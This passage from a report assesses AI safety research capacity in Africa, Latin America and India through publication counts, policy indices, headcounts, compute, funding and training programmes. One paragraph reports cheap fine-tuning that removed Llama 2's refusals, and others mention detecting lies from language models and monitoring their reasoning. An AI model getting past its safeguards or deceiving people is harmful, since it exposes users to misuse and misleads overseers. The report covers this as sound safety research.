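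Each country's total also depends on how articles are assigned to countries. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, its public dashboard, an article counts once for every country where at least one author's organisation is based. If our student in Nairobi writes a paper with nine people in London, it counts once for Kenya and once for the United Kingdom. If she moves to London and writes the next paper alone, it counts only for the United Kingdom.

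ETO also counts only articles with an English title or abstract, which leaves out a lot of Chinese research and some work in Spanish, Portuguese and French. It cannot identify a country for 28% of the organisations in its database. Those are probably smaller and less well-known institutions, so the missing data may lower the figures for poorer countries in particular.

The table shows the ten countries with the most articles. An article is "highly cited" if it is among the most-cited 10% of safety articles from its year, so a country with a typical record would have about 10% of its articles in that group.

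| Country | Articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 13.0 | 100 | 4.3% |
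| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 32.0 | under 100 | under 9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 26.9 | under 100 | under 11% |

No African or Latin American country appears in the table. Singapore published too few articles to be included, but 165 of them were highly cited, more than India had.

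#### The United States and India

The United States has about 340 million people, so its 11,829 articles come to about 35 per million. India has about 1.45 billion people and 2,327 articles, or 1.6 per million. For highly cited articles, the figures are 4.8 per million in the United States and 0.07 in India.

The American lead is therefore 5 to 1 in articles, 16 to 1 in highly cited articles, 22 to 1 in articles per person and 70 to 1 in highly cited articles per person. All four ratios are correct, and which one to use depends on the question. For an Indian government deciding whether it could staff a safety institute, the total matters, and India, with 2,327 articles, should easily have 30 suitable people. For a student at an ordinary Indian university looking for a supervisor nearby, the figures per person are a better guide.

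India's growth in output and its citation rate also support different conclusions about the shortage. Its output was nearly sixteen times higher in 2024 than in 2019, which could suggest that the shortage is resolving itself. But the average Indian article has 13 citations, about a quarter of the American figure, which could suggest that other researchers use little of this work.

The low citation rate is partly a result of the growth. An unusually large share of India's articles are recent, and an article from 2024 has had little time to collect citations. The highly cited share corrects for this because it compares each article only with others from the same year. India's share is still less than half of the expected 10%, so the age of the articles cannot fully explain the low citation rate.

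The rest may arise because the research is weaker, because researchers elsewhere overlook good work from universities they don't know, or because the program mislabels more of India's articles, such as ordinary medical AI papers that use a standard explainability tool. India needs more mentors if the research is weaker, but money for conferences and joint projects would help more if good work is being overlooked. Reading a random sample of 200 Indian articles would help settle this and would cost very little.

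A funder also can't easily use ETO's figures to see whether the concentration is changing. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covered 2018 to 2023 and found that 30% of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had at least one American author. In the new edition, which replaces 2018 with 2024, the figure is 11,829, or 21%. American output grew over this period, so the number should have risen. It probably fell mainly because ETO now has more accurate data on where authors work, a change mentioned in its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

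### Frontier safety papers in China

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counts a much smaller body of research. It includes only papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially and which are about large models or AI models for scientific research. It leaves out safety papers about smaller models, as well as work on protecting AI systems from theft or on autonomous weapons.

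Concordia found nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month over the previous seven months, for a total of about 130. ETO's six-year average for China is 94 articles a month, which would be more than 1,200 over 13 months. Concordia's definition therefore covers roughly one article for every ten that ETO counts, and probably fewer, since China's output in 2023 and 2024 was above that average.

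Concordia also counts research groups. It calls a group "key" if one of its researchers is among the last two or three names, usually the senior people, on at least three papers. This is useful where researchers are few, because it identifies people who can lead research and perhaps supervise students.

Concordia AI's count of key groups fell from 13 in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, although the number of papers was rising fast. The fall was due entirely to Concordia raising its standard for inclusion. The count had reached 28 by the 2026 edition, whose release Concordia's *AI Safety in China* newsletter announced on 14 July.

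The 2026 edition reports 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Two single months are weak evidence of a trend, since papers tend to appear around conference deadlines, but the rise from 15 a month in 2024 is too large for timing alone to explain.

Of the 28 groups, 20 are at universities. EconoTimes points out that none of these numbers measures funding or full-time jobs outside established institutions, and cites an essay by Nick Corvino that describes independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". So a country can rank second in the world for publications and still have very few openings for researchers outside universities and large companies.

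A researcher in São Paulo or Bangalore could probably apply Concordia's method to Brazil or India in a few weeks, and the result would be much more useful to a funder of frontier safety research than ETO's total.

### Indices of government policy

Publication counts leave out nearly all of Africa, so people writing about the continent often use indices that score governments. The Global Center on AI Governance, which also helps run the hub in Cape Town, produces the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its first edition found safety activity in 11 of the 41 African countries it assessed (26.8%).

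*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which cites the percentage, says it covers any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. This is a low bar, which a ministry could presumably meet without employing any researchers. The same paper lists only five African countries with meaningful activity, so the numbers can be quite different even within one paper.

The second edition, from July 2026, covers 135 countries, 39 of them African. The Center hired a local expert in each country to collect evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. The main change is a clearer distinction between having a policy and carrying it out. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports that only 45% of active policies in the Global South show evidence of implementation and that 78% of policy cases there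 are not legally binding. The announcement gives no new figure to compare with the 11 of 41.

Scores for responsible AI policy are evidently a poor guide to where the safety researchers are. African countries average 22 out of 100, against 35 for the world. Six score above the world average: Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco. South Africa is not among the six, although it has the hub and the fellowship in Cape Town. Nigeria has the highest score in Africa but is not one of the five countries with meaningful safety activity.

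#### The Global Index for AI Safety

Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Index for AI Safety*, scored 40 countries specifically on safety. The index has six parts, which they call pillars:

- the governance environment, which combines cybersecurity ratings from a United Nations agency with the number of reported AI incidents (more incidents mean a lower score)
- national institutions, such as AI safety institutes
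- laws and technical guidance related to AI safety
- research, measured in papers and patents
- participation in ten international meetings, statements and agreements
- preparation for existential risks, such as human extinction

The United States came first with 76.0 points, followed by the United Kingdom with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru came last with 15.8. South Africa, the only African country in the index, was 24th.

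Most of the pillars have little to do with research capacity, and some of the scoring is odd. Argentina came 13th, ahead of Italy and India, although it had taken part in none of the ten international activities and had no relevant laws or guidance on the list. It probably owes its place to an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", which Zeng and colleagues list among national AI safety institutions. But that unit is part of the security ministry, and its job is to use AI against crime. Counting institutions by name will mix up those that protect people from AI with those that use AI for policing.

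The pillar on existential risk barely distinguishes between most countries. Government plans account for 60% of the score, and no government had one. The other 40% comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave to six AI companies. Four were American, one British and one Chinese, so the other 37 countries had no company that could earn them points.

The ranking of countries can depend on how safety research is defined. For the index's research pillar, Zeng and colleagues searched a computer science database with keywords and an AI model, DeepSeek-R1, and found 9,521 safety papers from China and 9,319 from the United States. In ETO's count, the United States is far ahead. One reason may be that privacy and data security is among the largest topics in the index's count, whereas ETO excludes most research on privacy in machine learning. The two counts also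 use different databases and periods.

The team that made the index is based mainly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two Chinese government programmes funded it. This is a possible source of bias in the tables that China leads, but the overall ranking puts China behind the United States and the United Kingdom, so the index doesn't appear to be designed to favour China.

For most African countries, the bigger problem is that the index leaves them out. It did not assess Kenya, for example, although Kenya sent a delegation to the first meeting of the institutes' network, which would have earned it credit under the fifth pillar. A reader could not simply calculate Kenya's score and add it to the list, because parts of the index grade each country relative to the others in the sample. Adding Kenya or the other missing African countries would require recalculating those parts for every country.

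Rich countries can also rank differently on the two indices. Norway comes first in the world for responsible AI but 28th of 40 for AI safety. It has strong laws and public institutions, but in early 2025 it had no safety institute and had joined few of the international activities. A government could cite whichever index ranks it higher.

### Headcounts

A funder would most like to know how many people work on AI safety. The usual method is to list the organisations in the field, estimate how many staff at each one work on safety, and add up the results. One count from September 2025 reached about 1,100 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time people as one. About 600 did technical research and about 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy.

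The list came from web searches, and most of the staff numbers were estimates from organisations' websites. Some counts were too low and others too high. Someone at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley thought its technical staff numbered about 18, but the list counted 10. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was relevant, but the list counted 25 people there. One organisation, Apart Research, appears twice.

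Dewi Erwan's more recent estimate of two to three thousand people is about twice the September 2025 count of 1,100. The technical side had been growing by 21% a year, according to that count. At that rate, 1,100 people would have become about 1,350 by October 2026, when Erwan made his estimate. Faster hiring could explain some of the remaining difference, but Erwan's category of people "making AI go well" is also wider than people working for a safety organisation.

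Such headcounts miss most people who do safety research in the broad sense. ETO's figures imply a world total of about 56,000 articles in six years, or more than 9,000 a year. If 1,100 people had written them all, each would have averaged more than eight a year, and even more if papers had several authors. The great majority must come from people in university departments and companies that nobody lists as AI safety organisations.

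None of the published totals gives a breakdown by region. The September 2025 count names organisations, so readers can attempt one, but the result is not believable. Chinese groups account for about 45 people, or 4% of the total, while China accounts for 12% of ETO's articles. The list seems to include no organisations from Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

ILINA and AI Safety South Africa existed by then, so the true number for Africa was not zero. They may be missing from the list because they are small, because they mostly train people, or because whoever compiled it had never heard of them. The last possibility matters for funders, because a group in Nairobi that does not appear in an English web search will also be hard for a donor in San Francisco to find.

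### How India scores on each measure

India ranks fifth in the world in ETO's count of articles and ties with Italy for eighth in highly cited ones. Zeng and colleagues found 784 Indian safety papers, a third of ETO's number, and ranked the country 15th of 40 overall. India is outside the top five in Asia on the Global Index on Responsible AI, and the headcount by organisation includes nobody in India.

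| Measure | India | Singapore | Brazil | South Africa | Kenya |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles, 2019–2024 (ETO) | 2,327 | under 931 | under 931 | under 931 | under 931 |
| Highly cited articles (ETO) | 100 | 165 | under 100 | under 100 | under 100 |
| Safety papers (Zeng and colleagues) | 784 | 745 | 277 | not given separately | not assessed |
| Safety index, rank out of 40 (Zeng and colleagues) | 15th | 6th | 20th | 24th | not assessed |
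| Responsible AI score out of 100 (Global Center on AI Governance) | outside Asia's top five | 45.2 | 63.3 | outside Africa's top six | 39.5 |
| Organisations in the 2025 headcount | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

India's fifth place is the most misleading of these results for frontier safety. It overstates India's research in that area because ETO's broad definition includes much work on explainability and bias, and India has so many AI researchers that even a small fraction of them will produce many articles. The headcount understates India's capacity, as the hundreds of proposals for the government's safety projects show.

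Averaging these results into a single score would have no clear meaning, because one count is too broad and another is close to zero. Taken separately, the measures suggest that India has many people who could do safety research, few papers that others build on, and few or no organisations that specialise in it. A funder could act on that by paying for senior posts.

Singapore's figures suggest a small, strong research community, as one would expect from its universities. Brazil's high score for responsible AI reflects its policies, and is weak evidence of whether a machine-learning researcher in São Paulo could find a safety job. Kenya's only actual score is also for policy. ILINA's fellows, the volunteers at AI Safety East Africa and our student do not appear in the table.

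### What a better measure would include

The most direct way to measure a shortage is to start with decisions that need research. A government could list the AI systems that its ministries, hospitals and police bought in a year, then count how many were tested before purchase by someone independent of the seller. If Kenya had bought 20 systems and three had been independently tested, it would know it was short of testers and could estimate how many more to hire. Few governments could produce such a list today. The Global Center on AI Governance found that only 18% of countries require public disclosure of the AI systems their governments use.

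SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 of them had published model-specific safety results, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Yet Chinese researchers were publishing dozens of frontier safety papers a month by 2026, so a count of papers is a poor guide to whether anyone has published tests of the products people use.

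An institute could raise its count of completed tests by running easy ones. A better measure would be the number of tests whose results reached a regulator or buyer before a decision. No country appears to publish this number.

A good measure would also count people in lasting posts, meaning jobs that have secure funding for at least three more years and involve safety research for most of the week. A simple headcount of the Cape Town hub could include its 20 students, but none of them has a lasting post, and the staff depend on a grant. University and institute websites list staff but rarely show how long their funding will last, so whoever does the count would have to ask.

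Research output should count as a country's own only if people there led it. One reasonable rule is to require that both the first author, who usually did most of the work, and the last author, who usually supervised it, work in the country. Under this rule, the Brazilian study of hate speech would count for Brazil, but TukaBench would not count as African output because its lead authors work in Montreal. The rule excludes some good partnerships, and policy reports need a separate count because they often list authors alphabetically.

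Most of the data for this already exist. ETO's *Documentation* for another of its tools describes how to apply the same safety labels to OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, so anyone should be able to count articles from countries outside the top ten. The labels will contain the same errors, but in a country with only a few dozen articles, one person could read them all and remove the mistakes in a week or two.

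The hardest thing to measure is how many people stay in the field. Programmes often survey participants when a course ends, but a place gains lasting capacity only if some of them are still doing safety work three years later, and a funder needs to know in which country. Very little of this information exists for Africa, partly because the programmes are so new. AI Safety East Africa gave its first 22 certificates in 2025, so the earliest three-year figure would come in 2028. A volunteer could contact all 22 people, including any who have left the field and would be least likely to answer a survey.

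## What holds research back where researchers are scarce

The Cape Town fellowship had far more applicants than places, and mentors had agreed to take part, but it had money for only six fellows. Another $20,500 would have paid for a seventh. Money was the binding constraint, meaning the obstacle that has to be eased before easing any other does much good. The programme had capacity for fifteen fellows, and beyond that number something other than money would have limited it.

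A country is harder to diagnose than a fellowship because it usually lacks several things at once.

### Mentors

A student can learn from a textbook how to train a model, but she needs a mentor to tell her which safety questions look promising but can't be tested. A machine-learning professor in São Paulo can teach her statistics and find mistakes in her code, but may not know that a group in Berkeley tried the same experiment last year and gave up.

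The shortage tends to last because mentors train the next mentors. Suppose that it takes six years to produce one. If m is the number of mentors a city has now, s the number of students each supervises in that time, r the share of students who stay and become mentors, and v the number of mentors who arrive from elsewhere, then

mentors in six years = m × (1 + s × r) + v

Suppose each mentor supervises four students every six years, and one of the four stays and becomes a mentor. With no arrivals, a city that starts with two mentors will have four after six years and eight after twelve, while a city that starts with none will still have none, however many students apply. If three mentors move to that city in each six-year period, it will have three after six years and nine after twelve. These numbers are illustrative, but a city without mentors depends on arrivals.

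Latin America is short of AI safety researchers partly because its organised safety efforts are new. The oldest date from 2022, so hardly anyone who entered the field through them has had time to finish a doctorate.

Remote supervision helps with part of the problem. Nairobi is two or three hours ahead of London, so a weekly call is easy to arrange, but it is ten or eleven hours ahead of San Francisco, so someone has to call very early or very late. A mentor abroad can suggest a question and criticise a draft, but usually won't notice that a student has been stuck for days, and can't offer her a job in Kenya. The Cape Town fellowship also pays research managers, at about $1,800 per fellow. If they can keep projects moving between calls, they are a cheap way to let each mentor support more fellows.

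A senior researcher who takes a visiting post in Nairobi for a term could work beside students every day and help a local lecturer supervise a first safety thesis. After the visitor leaves, the lecturer can supervise the next thesis with less help. A two-week visit is unlikely to achieve this, because most of it will go on lectures that students could have watched online.

### Computing power

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, as Agbeyangi and Lukose report in *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). They cite a listing of 256 data centres on the continent, compared with 540 in the United Kingdom. More than half of the African centres are in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Morocco and Egypt.

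Many of these centres run ordinary websites and business software, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI compute. A United Nations scientific panel found that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). All other countries, including most rich ones, share the rest.

These shares matter a great deal to a country that wants to build a frontier model, but less to a safety researcher, who can rent chips in Frankfurt from a laptop in Nairobi if she has the money and a reliable connection. A reliable connection can also be hard to get. Agbeyangi and Lukose describe daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa, and report that a gigabyte of mobile data costs about 5% of average monthly income across the continent. In 2025, 36% of Africans used the internet, compared with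 74% of people worldwide.

Poor internet connections probably do the most harm early, by keeping people from ever taking an online course. They also limit what researchers can study. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) points out that weak telecommunications and computing infrastructure makes it harder to collect and process local data, which is the evidence researchers in these countries most need.

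#### The gap in spending on AI

Researchers increasingly need money for AI agents as well as chips. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, 60 working days would cost $144,000, about seven times the full cost of a Cape Town fellow (roughly $20,500). The fellow's compute allowance of around $400 would cover a sixth of one day.

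The comparison exaggerates the disadvantage somewhat. OpenAI pays less than the list price to run its own models, and a researcher with a nearly unlimited budget will spend some of it on things that hardly matter.

Prices are also falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, which is a thirteenfold drop each year. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, and research may not follow the same trend. If it did, then a year from now, work that costs $2,400 today would cost about $185, and the fellow's allowance would cover two days of it.

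By then OpenAI's researchers will have better models, so the fellow will still be behind them. This is a serious handicap if she is trying to reach a result before a company does, but not if she is testing a clinic's chatbot in Swahili.

#### Shared clusters

One remedy is for many researchers to share a cluster, a large group of chips that work together. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, lends time on its cluster for free. The cluster's size is unclear, because the Center's *Compute Cluster* page gives 256 chips, while its *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* gives 80.

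Access is a bigger difficulty than size. The center accepts new outside users only if they have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, an American funder. An earlier application form, the Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, was "primarily for professors". The center lists 16 academics as examples of those it supports, of whom 12 work in the United States and the others in the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Germany and South Korea. These may be sensible ways to ration scarce chips, but they favour people with a senior post or a large grant, and our student has neither.

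The African Compute Initiative should be easier for her to use. According to the University of Cape Town's *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026), the cluster should open by about March 2027. It should have around 100 users in its first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the end of its third year. Researchers with unreliable connections will be able to prepare a job offline, send it when they reconnect and collect the results later. The British and Canadian governments are paying for it through a £58 million programme that also covers other AI work.

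Participants at a planning workshop in May 2026 stressed that researchers need storage, training and technical support as well as chips, as Thwani reports in *African Compute Initiative's inception workshop advances shared vision for AI infrastructure* (2026). The university plans to hire four more technical staff. Rob Simmonds, who helps run its existing research cloud, warned that a cluster loses value fastest in its first 18 months, so getting it running quickly and reliably matters more than maximum performance.

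A delay might be expensive. Sixty-four chips at $25,000 each, about the price of a top AI chip in late 2024, would cost $1.6 million. If the chips lost half their value in 18 months, each month they sat idle would waste roughly $44,000, enough to fund two Cape Town fellows.

The organisers also have to decide who can use the chips. Georgina Rakotonirainy, a statistician at the university, told the workshop that different ideas of fairness can conflict. Suppose one university has 200 users and another has five. Splitting the time equally between the universities gives each person at the smaller one forty times as much, while making every user wait equally long gives nearly all the time to the larger one. Participants also described projects in African languages, health and climate that need more compute, so safety researchers will have to compete for it.

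*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends that public schemes prioritize research that companies are likely to neglect, including work on the safety of large models. The Cape Town cluster and Uganda's new National AI Research Cloud could follow this advice by each reserving a small share of computing time for safety tests. Uganda's research network, RENU, set up the cloud with Makerere University, and it provides chips and storage for research data.

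#### Research that needs little compute

Some important safety research needs only a small budget. In a paper listed by the Center for AI Safety, Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain Meta's Llama 2 so that it refused fewer than 1% of harmful instructions. A Cape Town fellow could nearly have paid for this out of her allowance. The result was a useful warning because anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards.

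Another paper on the list describes a lie detector for language models. After a suspected lie, the researchers ask the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and use its answers to judge whether it lied. Much of the difficulty in such work is thinking of the method. Testing public models in local languages is also cheap, as is most policy research.

Other questions are expensive to study. A researcher who wants to know how a dangerous behaviour develops may have to train many models from scratch, and one who studies AI agents may have to run the same long task hundreds of times. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* reports that academics are less represented in fields that need a lot of compute. A group in Nairobi can do excellent work with little money, but it will have fewer subjects to choose from than a group in London.

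### Access to models

The simplest form of access to a model is a chat window. A programming interface lets researchers send thousands of questions automatically, and some developers also let outsiders fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Researchers have the most access to open-weight models, whose internals they can study.

Our student can get each of these for at least some models. But to study the internals of a closed frontier model, or to test one before its release, she would need an agreement with the developer or a joint project with an institute that has one. Lack of access is the main limit on this research, and neither a donor's money nor more chips in Cape Town would remove it.

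The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers in poorer countries tend to rely on open-weight models, most of which come from countries with strong digital infrastructure. These models' weakness in local languages makes it harder to build a product in Yoruba, but it gives safety researchers something to study.

### Money

Coefficient Giving has been the main funder of safety training and community-building in Latin America. One author estimates its grants there at roughly $800,000. That sum covers several years, while Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million worldwide in 2025 alone. If the $800,000 covers four years, the region received about $200,000 a year, or 0.13% of the 2025 total, although it has about 8% of the world's population.

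The true share is higher because some of the worldwide money pays for online courses and fellowships that Latin Americans can join, but it would still be small even if it were ten times higher.

Public science councils in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico fund AI research but have no identifiable budget for safety. A development bank and Amazon have given larger sums to LatamGPT, which is mainly meant to represent local languages and give the region its own language model. Researchers can sometimes get public money for a safety project by describing it as ordinary language research. The Goiás study of hate speech had Brazilian public funding, so this works for at least some subjects.

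#### Dependence on one donor

A field with one main donor can collapse for reasons unrelated to its work. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, so did a charitable fund that had quickly become one of the largest supporters of AI safety. In Latin America, the failure led the effective altruism community, then the main way into the field, to cancel its outreach.

If a donor has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing each year, a group that depends entirely on that donor has about a 33% chance of keeping its funding for five years. With two such donors, either of whom could keep the group open, the chance rises to about 82% if the group quickly replaces any donor who leaves. This assumes the donors decide independently, but donors who know the same people and read the same arguments may well leave together.

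AI Safety South Africa has reduced its risk a little by raising money from several funders. Its appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support individual projects, lists $117,000 from Coefficient Giving for general costs and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on testing methods. For the fellowship, it had $30,000 from a smaller safety fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The pledge depended on raising another $35,000, although the organisers expected the foundation to drop this condition.

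The largest of these grants was for research, which suggests that a group with some technical skill can find money beyond the usual donors. But none of the four funders is African.

#### Doubts about foreign money

Foreign funding can also make people doubt that a group chooses its own research questions. If American donors with links to effective altruism pay for nearly every safety programme in a region, a university in Bogotá may hesitate to host one for fear of appearing to act on the donors' behalf. Without a local host, the programme remains dependent on the same donors.

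Accepting money from abroad is normal in research, and the University of Cape Town describes its British- and Canadian-funded cluster as African-led. Doubts about foreign funding are more reasonable when a donor has strong views about which AI risks matter most. A donor could reduce these doubts by letting local judges choose who gets the money. Even a small contribution from the host university would help, because it would show that somebody local wants the work.

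### Visas and conferences

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists visa restrictions and cost among the barriers that often keep qualified researchers from attending major conferences, particularly researchers from poorer countries. It gives no refusal rates or prices. Conference organisers could easily supply better evidence by publishing, for each country, how many researchers with accepted papers applied for a visa and how many got one in time.

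Missing a conference matters more in a field where people often hire those they already know. A student who presents by video can still give her talk, but she won't meet potential employers between sessions. If she expects to be unable to attend, she may send her paper to a cheaper, closer venue, where fewer people will read or cite it. The paper may also add less to publication counts, which give most weight to well-known venues.

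Cost would keep many people away even if every visa were approved. The Cape Town budget includes about $1,000 per fellow for travel, which might not cover a return flight to California, let alone a hotel and the conference fee.

The obvious way to reduce visa barriers is to hold more events in the Global South. The Cape Town fellowship was partly meant for researchers from any country who face restrictive visa rules elsewhere. Some fellows will still need a South African visa, but they will meet others there who want to build the field in Africa.

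Visas are therefore a serious obstacle for people who hope to join an existing centre, but matter less to those who already have a good job and a mentor at home.

### Jobs

Latin America has no permanent university laboratory for technical AI safety. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, probably the region's largest safety community, has a couple of hundred members. It runs weekly workshops where members reimplement recent safety papers, and offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend. Members have published on monitoring the reasoning that AI models write out before answering, and on having models debate each other so that a person can judge which is right.

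Most of these papers began in hackathons, short events in which teams try to finish a project in a few days. A team can find an interesting result in a weekend, but it rarely has time to check whether the result is wrong. Many of the participants in Buenos Aires then have to return to their paid work, whereas in a laboratory they could spend the next six months repeating the experiment on other models and then pass the code to a new student.

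The lack of jobs also discourages people from starting. A machine-learning student in São Paulo who switched to safety would move from a field where companies are hiring to one where nobody nearby is. She may take a safety course, enjoy it and still sensibly stay in her current field. Others will take a job abroad. An organiser who sees only the falling numbers could wrongly conclude that students aren't interested.

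### Whether computers attract researchers or stand idle

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether building a computing cluster would help a country with few AI researchers attract and train more, or whether the chips would stand unused because too few people know how to use them. The answer affects how governments should spend a lot of money. The 2026 edition has no section on the subject.

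People who expect a cluster to attract researchers can argue that a good student has little reason to stay at a university where she can't run her experiments. Others can argue that the cluster will stand idle because people still need to be trained to use it, and that its chips will be out of date before the first students graduate.

The University of Cape Town's experience is some evidence against the view that chips would sit idle. The university reports that its main computing cluster is increasingly oversubscribed, and that its separate research cloud, which began with astronomy and biology, has more than 600 active users. But it is one of Africa's strongest universities, and South Africa was training astronomers for a giant radio telescope at the same time. A cluster at a university with two machine-learning lecturers could easily be used much less.

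India's experience suggests that skills can come first. According to the same 2025 report, the country's concentration of skilled AI workers has grown by 263% since 2016, mostly before the government announced its 18,000 chips. But Indian companies had their own computers, and a large software industry gave people a reason to learn.

The report also finds no evidence that skills training in poorer countries has led to more significant AI models. But model building is a poor test of whether training helps safety research, because a student who learns to find dangerous failures in somebody else's model has learned something valuable even if her country never builds one.

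#### An experiment that would settle it

A funder could answer the question by randomly assigning 40 similar university departments to four groups of ten. The first would get computing credits, the second a visiting mentor and training, the third both, and the fourth neither until the study ended. After three years, researchers would measure how much of any credits each department had used and how many people in the department were doing safety research.

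If compute attracts talent, departments with credits alone should end up with more researchers than those with neither. If it stands idle without skilled people, those departments should leave much of their credit unspent and gain hardly anyone. We can also calculate how much more compute achieves when there is a mentor:

extra effect = (both − mentor only) − (credits only − neither)

Suppose the departments with neither credits nor a mentor average one researcher, those with credits alone also average one, those with a mentor alone average three, and those with both average six. Credits would have added three researchers in departments with a mentor and none in those without, so a funder should pay for a mentor first and then add credits.

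At $10,000 per department, the credits would cost $200,000, and the mentors would cost much more. Credits also differ somewhat from a cluster, which needs a local building, reliable power and technicians. The African Compute Initiative could test the effect of an actual cluster by connecting universities in random order, but with only about five universities, the evidence would be weak.

### Which obstacle binds first

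Compute is probably not the first obstacle for most beginners. The organisers in Cape Town planned to spend only 2% of their budget on it, and doubling that would have cost $400 per fellow. But mentors who know that the compute budget is small won't propose expensive projects, so a low figure can understate the need for compute.

In places that already have keen students, such as Nairobi and Buenos Aires, the most important shortage seems to be of long-term jobs for people who can supervise. If such a job in Nairobi cost $40,000 a year, including overheads, five years would cost $200,000, slightly less than ten Cape Town fellowships. Those fellowships would fund two and a half years of research in total. The supervisor could do five years of research while guiding four students at a time, though the students' stipends would be an extra cost.

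The job only helps if somebody good can fill it. In a country with no experienced safety researcher, the money would be better spent on bringing in a visitor for a year, or on a doctorate elsewhere with a guaranteed post at home afterwards. Singapore has enough institutions but too few researchers, so a new post there may only move a researcher from one institution to another.

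## What training programmes have produced and where their graduates go

A funder choosing between a supervisor's post and ten fellowships would want to know what earlier fellows did next. Most programmes in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia are only a few years old, and nearly all the evidence about them was written by their organisers, often while they were raising money.

### Condor Camp in Brazil and South Africa

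Condor Camp introduced university students to AI safety through short residential courses. Its team ran three camps for Brazilians, then used the same format in South Africa in November 2024. There, 24 people spent a week on lectures, exercises and career workshops, at a cost of about $61,000, or $2,500 a person.

Condor Camp reported that 32% of its Brazilian alumni had shifted towards careers in AI safety and that 4% held AI safety positions. The camps were small, so 4% is only a handful of people, and one of the two examples given of a "position" is a place on SPAR, which is part-time training. Two alumni also wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers. They started a class on it at their university in Rio de Janeiro, and a class like that can continue after a camp has ended.

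In South Africa, eight of the 24 applied for entry-level programmes or jobs. All eight passed the first screening, and two got further. Six were building local groups, including the first AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

The organisers also asked participants, before and after the week, what might keep them out of the field:

| Worry | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
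| Not knowing enough | 15 (60%) | 8 (32%) |
| Lack of contacts | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) |
| Unclear career path | 11 (44%) | 8 (32%) |
| Funding | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) |

A week of teaching can make students feel better informed without giving them an income. Their worry about funding doubled, perhaps because they had learned how few jobs there were.

#### What a survey of 25 people can show

With so few people, luck could explain some of these changes. How convincing the fall from 15 to 8 is depends on how many individuals changed their answers. If seven people lost the worry about knowledge and nobody gained it, luck alone would produce a result that one-sided about once in 64 tries. If ten lost it and three gained it, the chance would be about one in eleven. The published totals are consistent with both cases.

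Missing answers could also make the fall look larger than it was. The percentages imply 25 people, one more than the camp's stated attendance, while a rating elsewhere in the same report matches only 18 answers. If just 18 people answered the second question about worries, eight of them would be 44%, and the fall would be much smaller.

The survey had no control group of similar students who didn't attend. This is less serious than usual for the findings on knowledge, because few students learn much about AI safety in a week without a course. But participants knew who was asking, and may have answered favourably out of kindness to their hosts.

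A control group matters far more for careers, because students who apply to such a camp are already interested in the subject. Condor Camp tried to address this by asking people at its latest Brazilian camp how likely they would have been to achieve similar things without it, and 82% of those who answered said "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These answers are useful, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise.

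Follow-up surveys also miss some participants. Condor Camp contacted two Brazilian cohorts after 6 and 12 months and got answers from 70%, of whom 76% agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety. If everyone who didn't reply would have disagreed, the share across all those contacted would be 53%.

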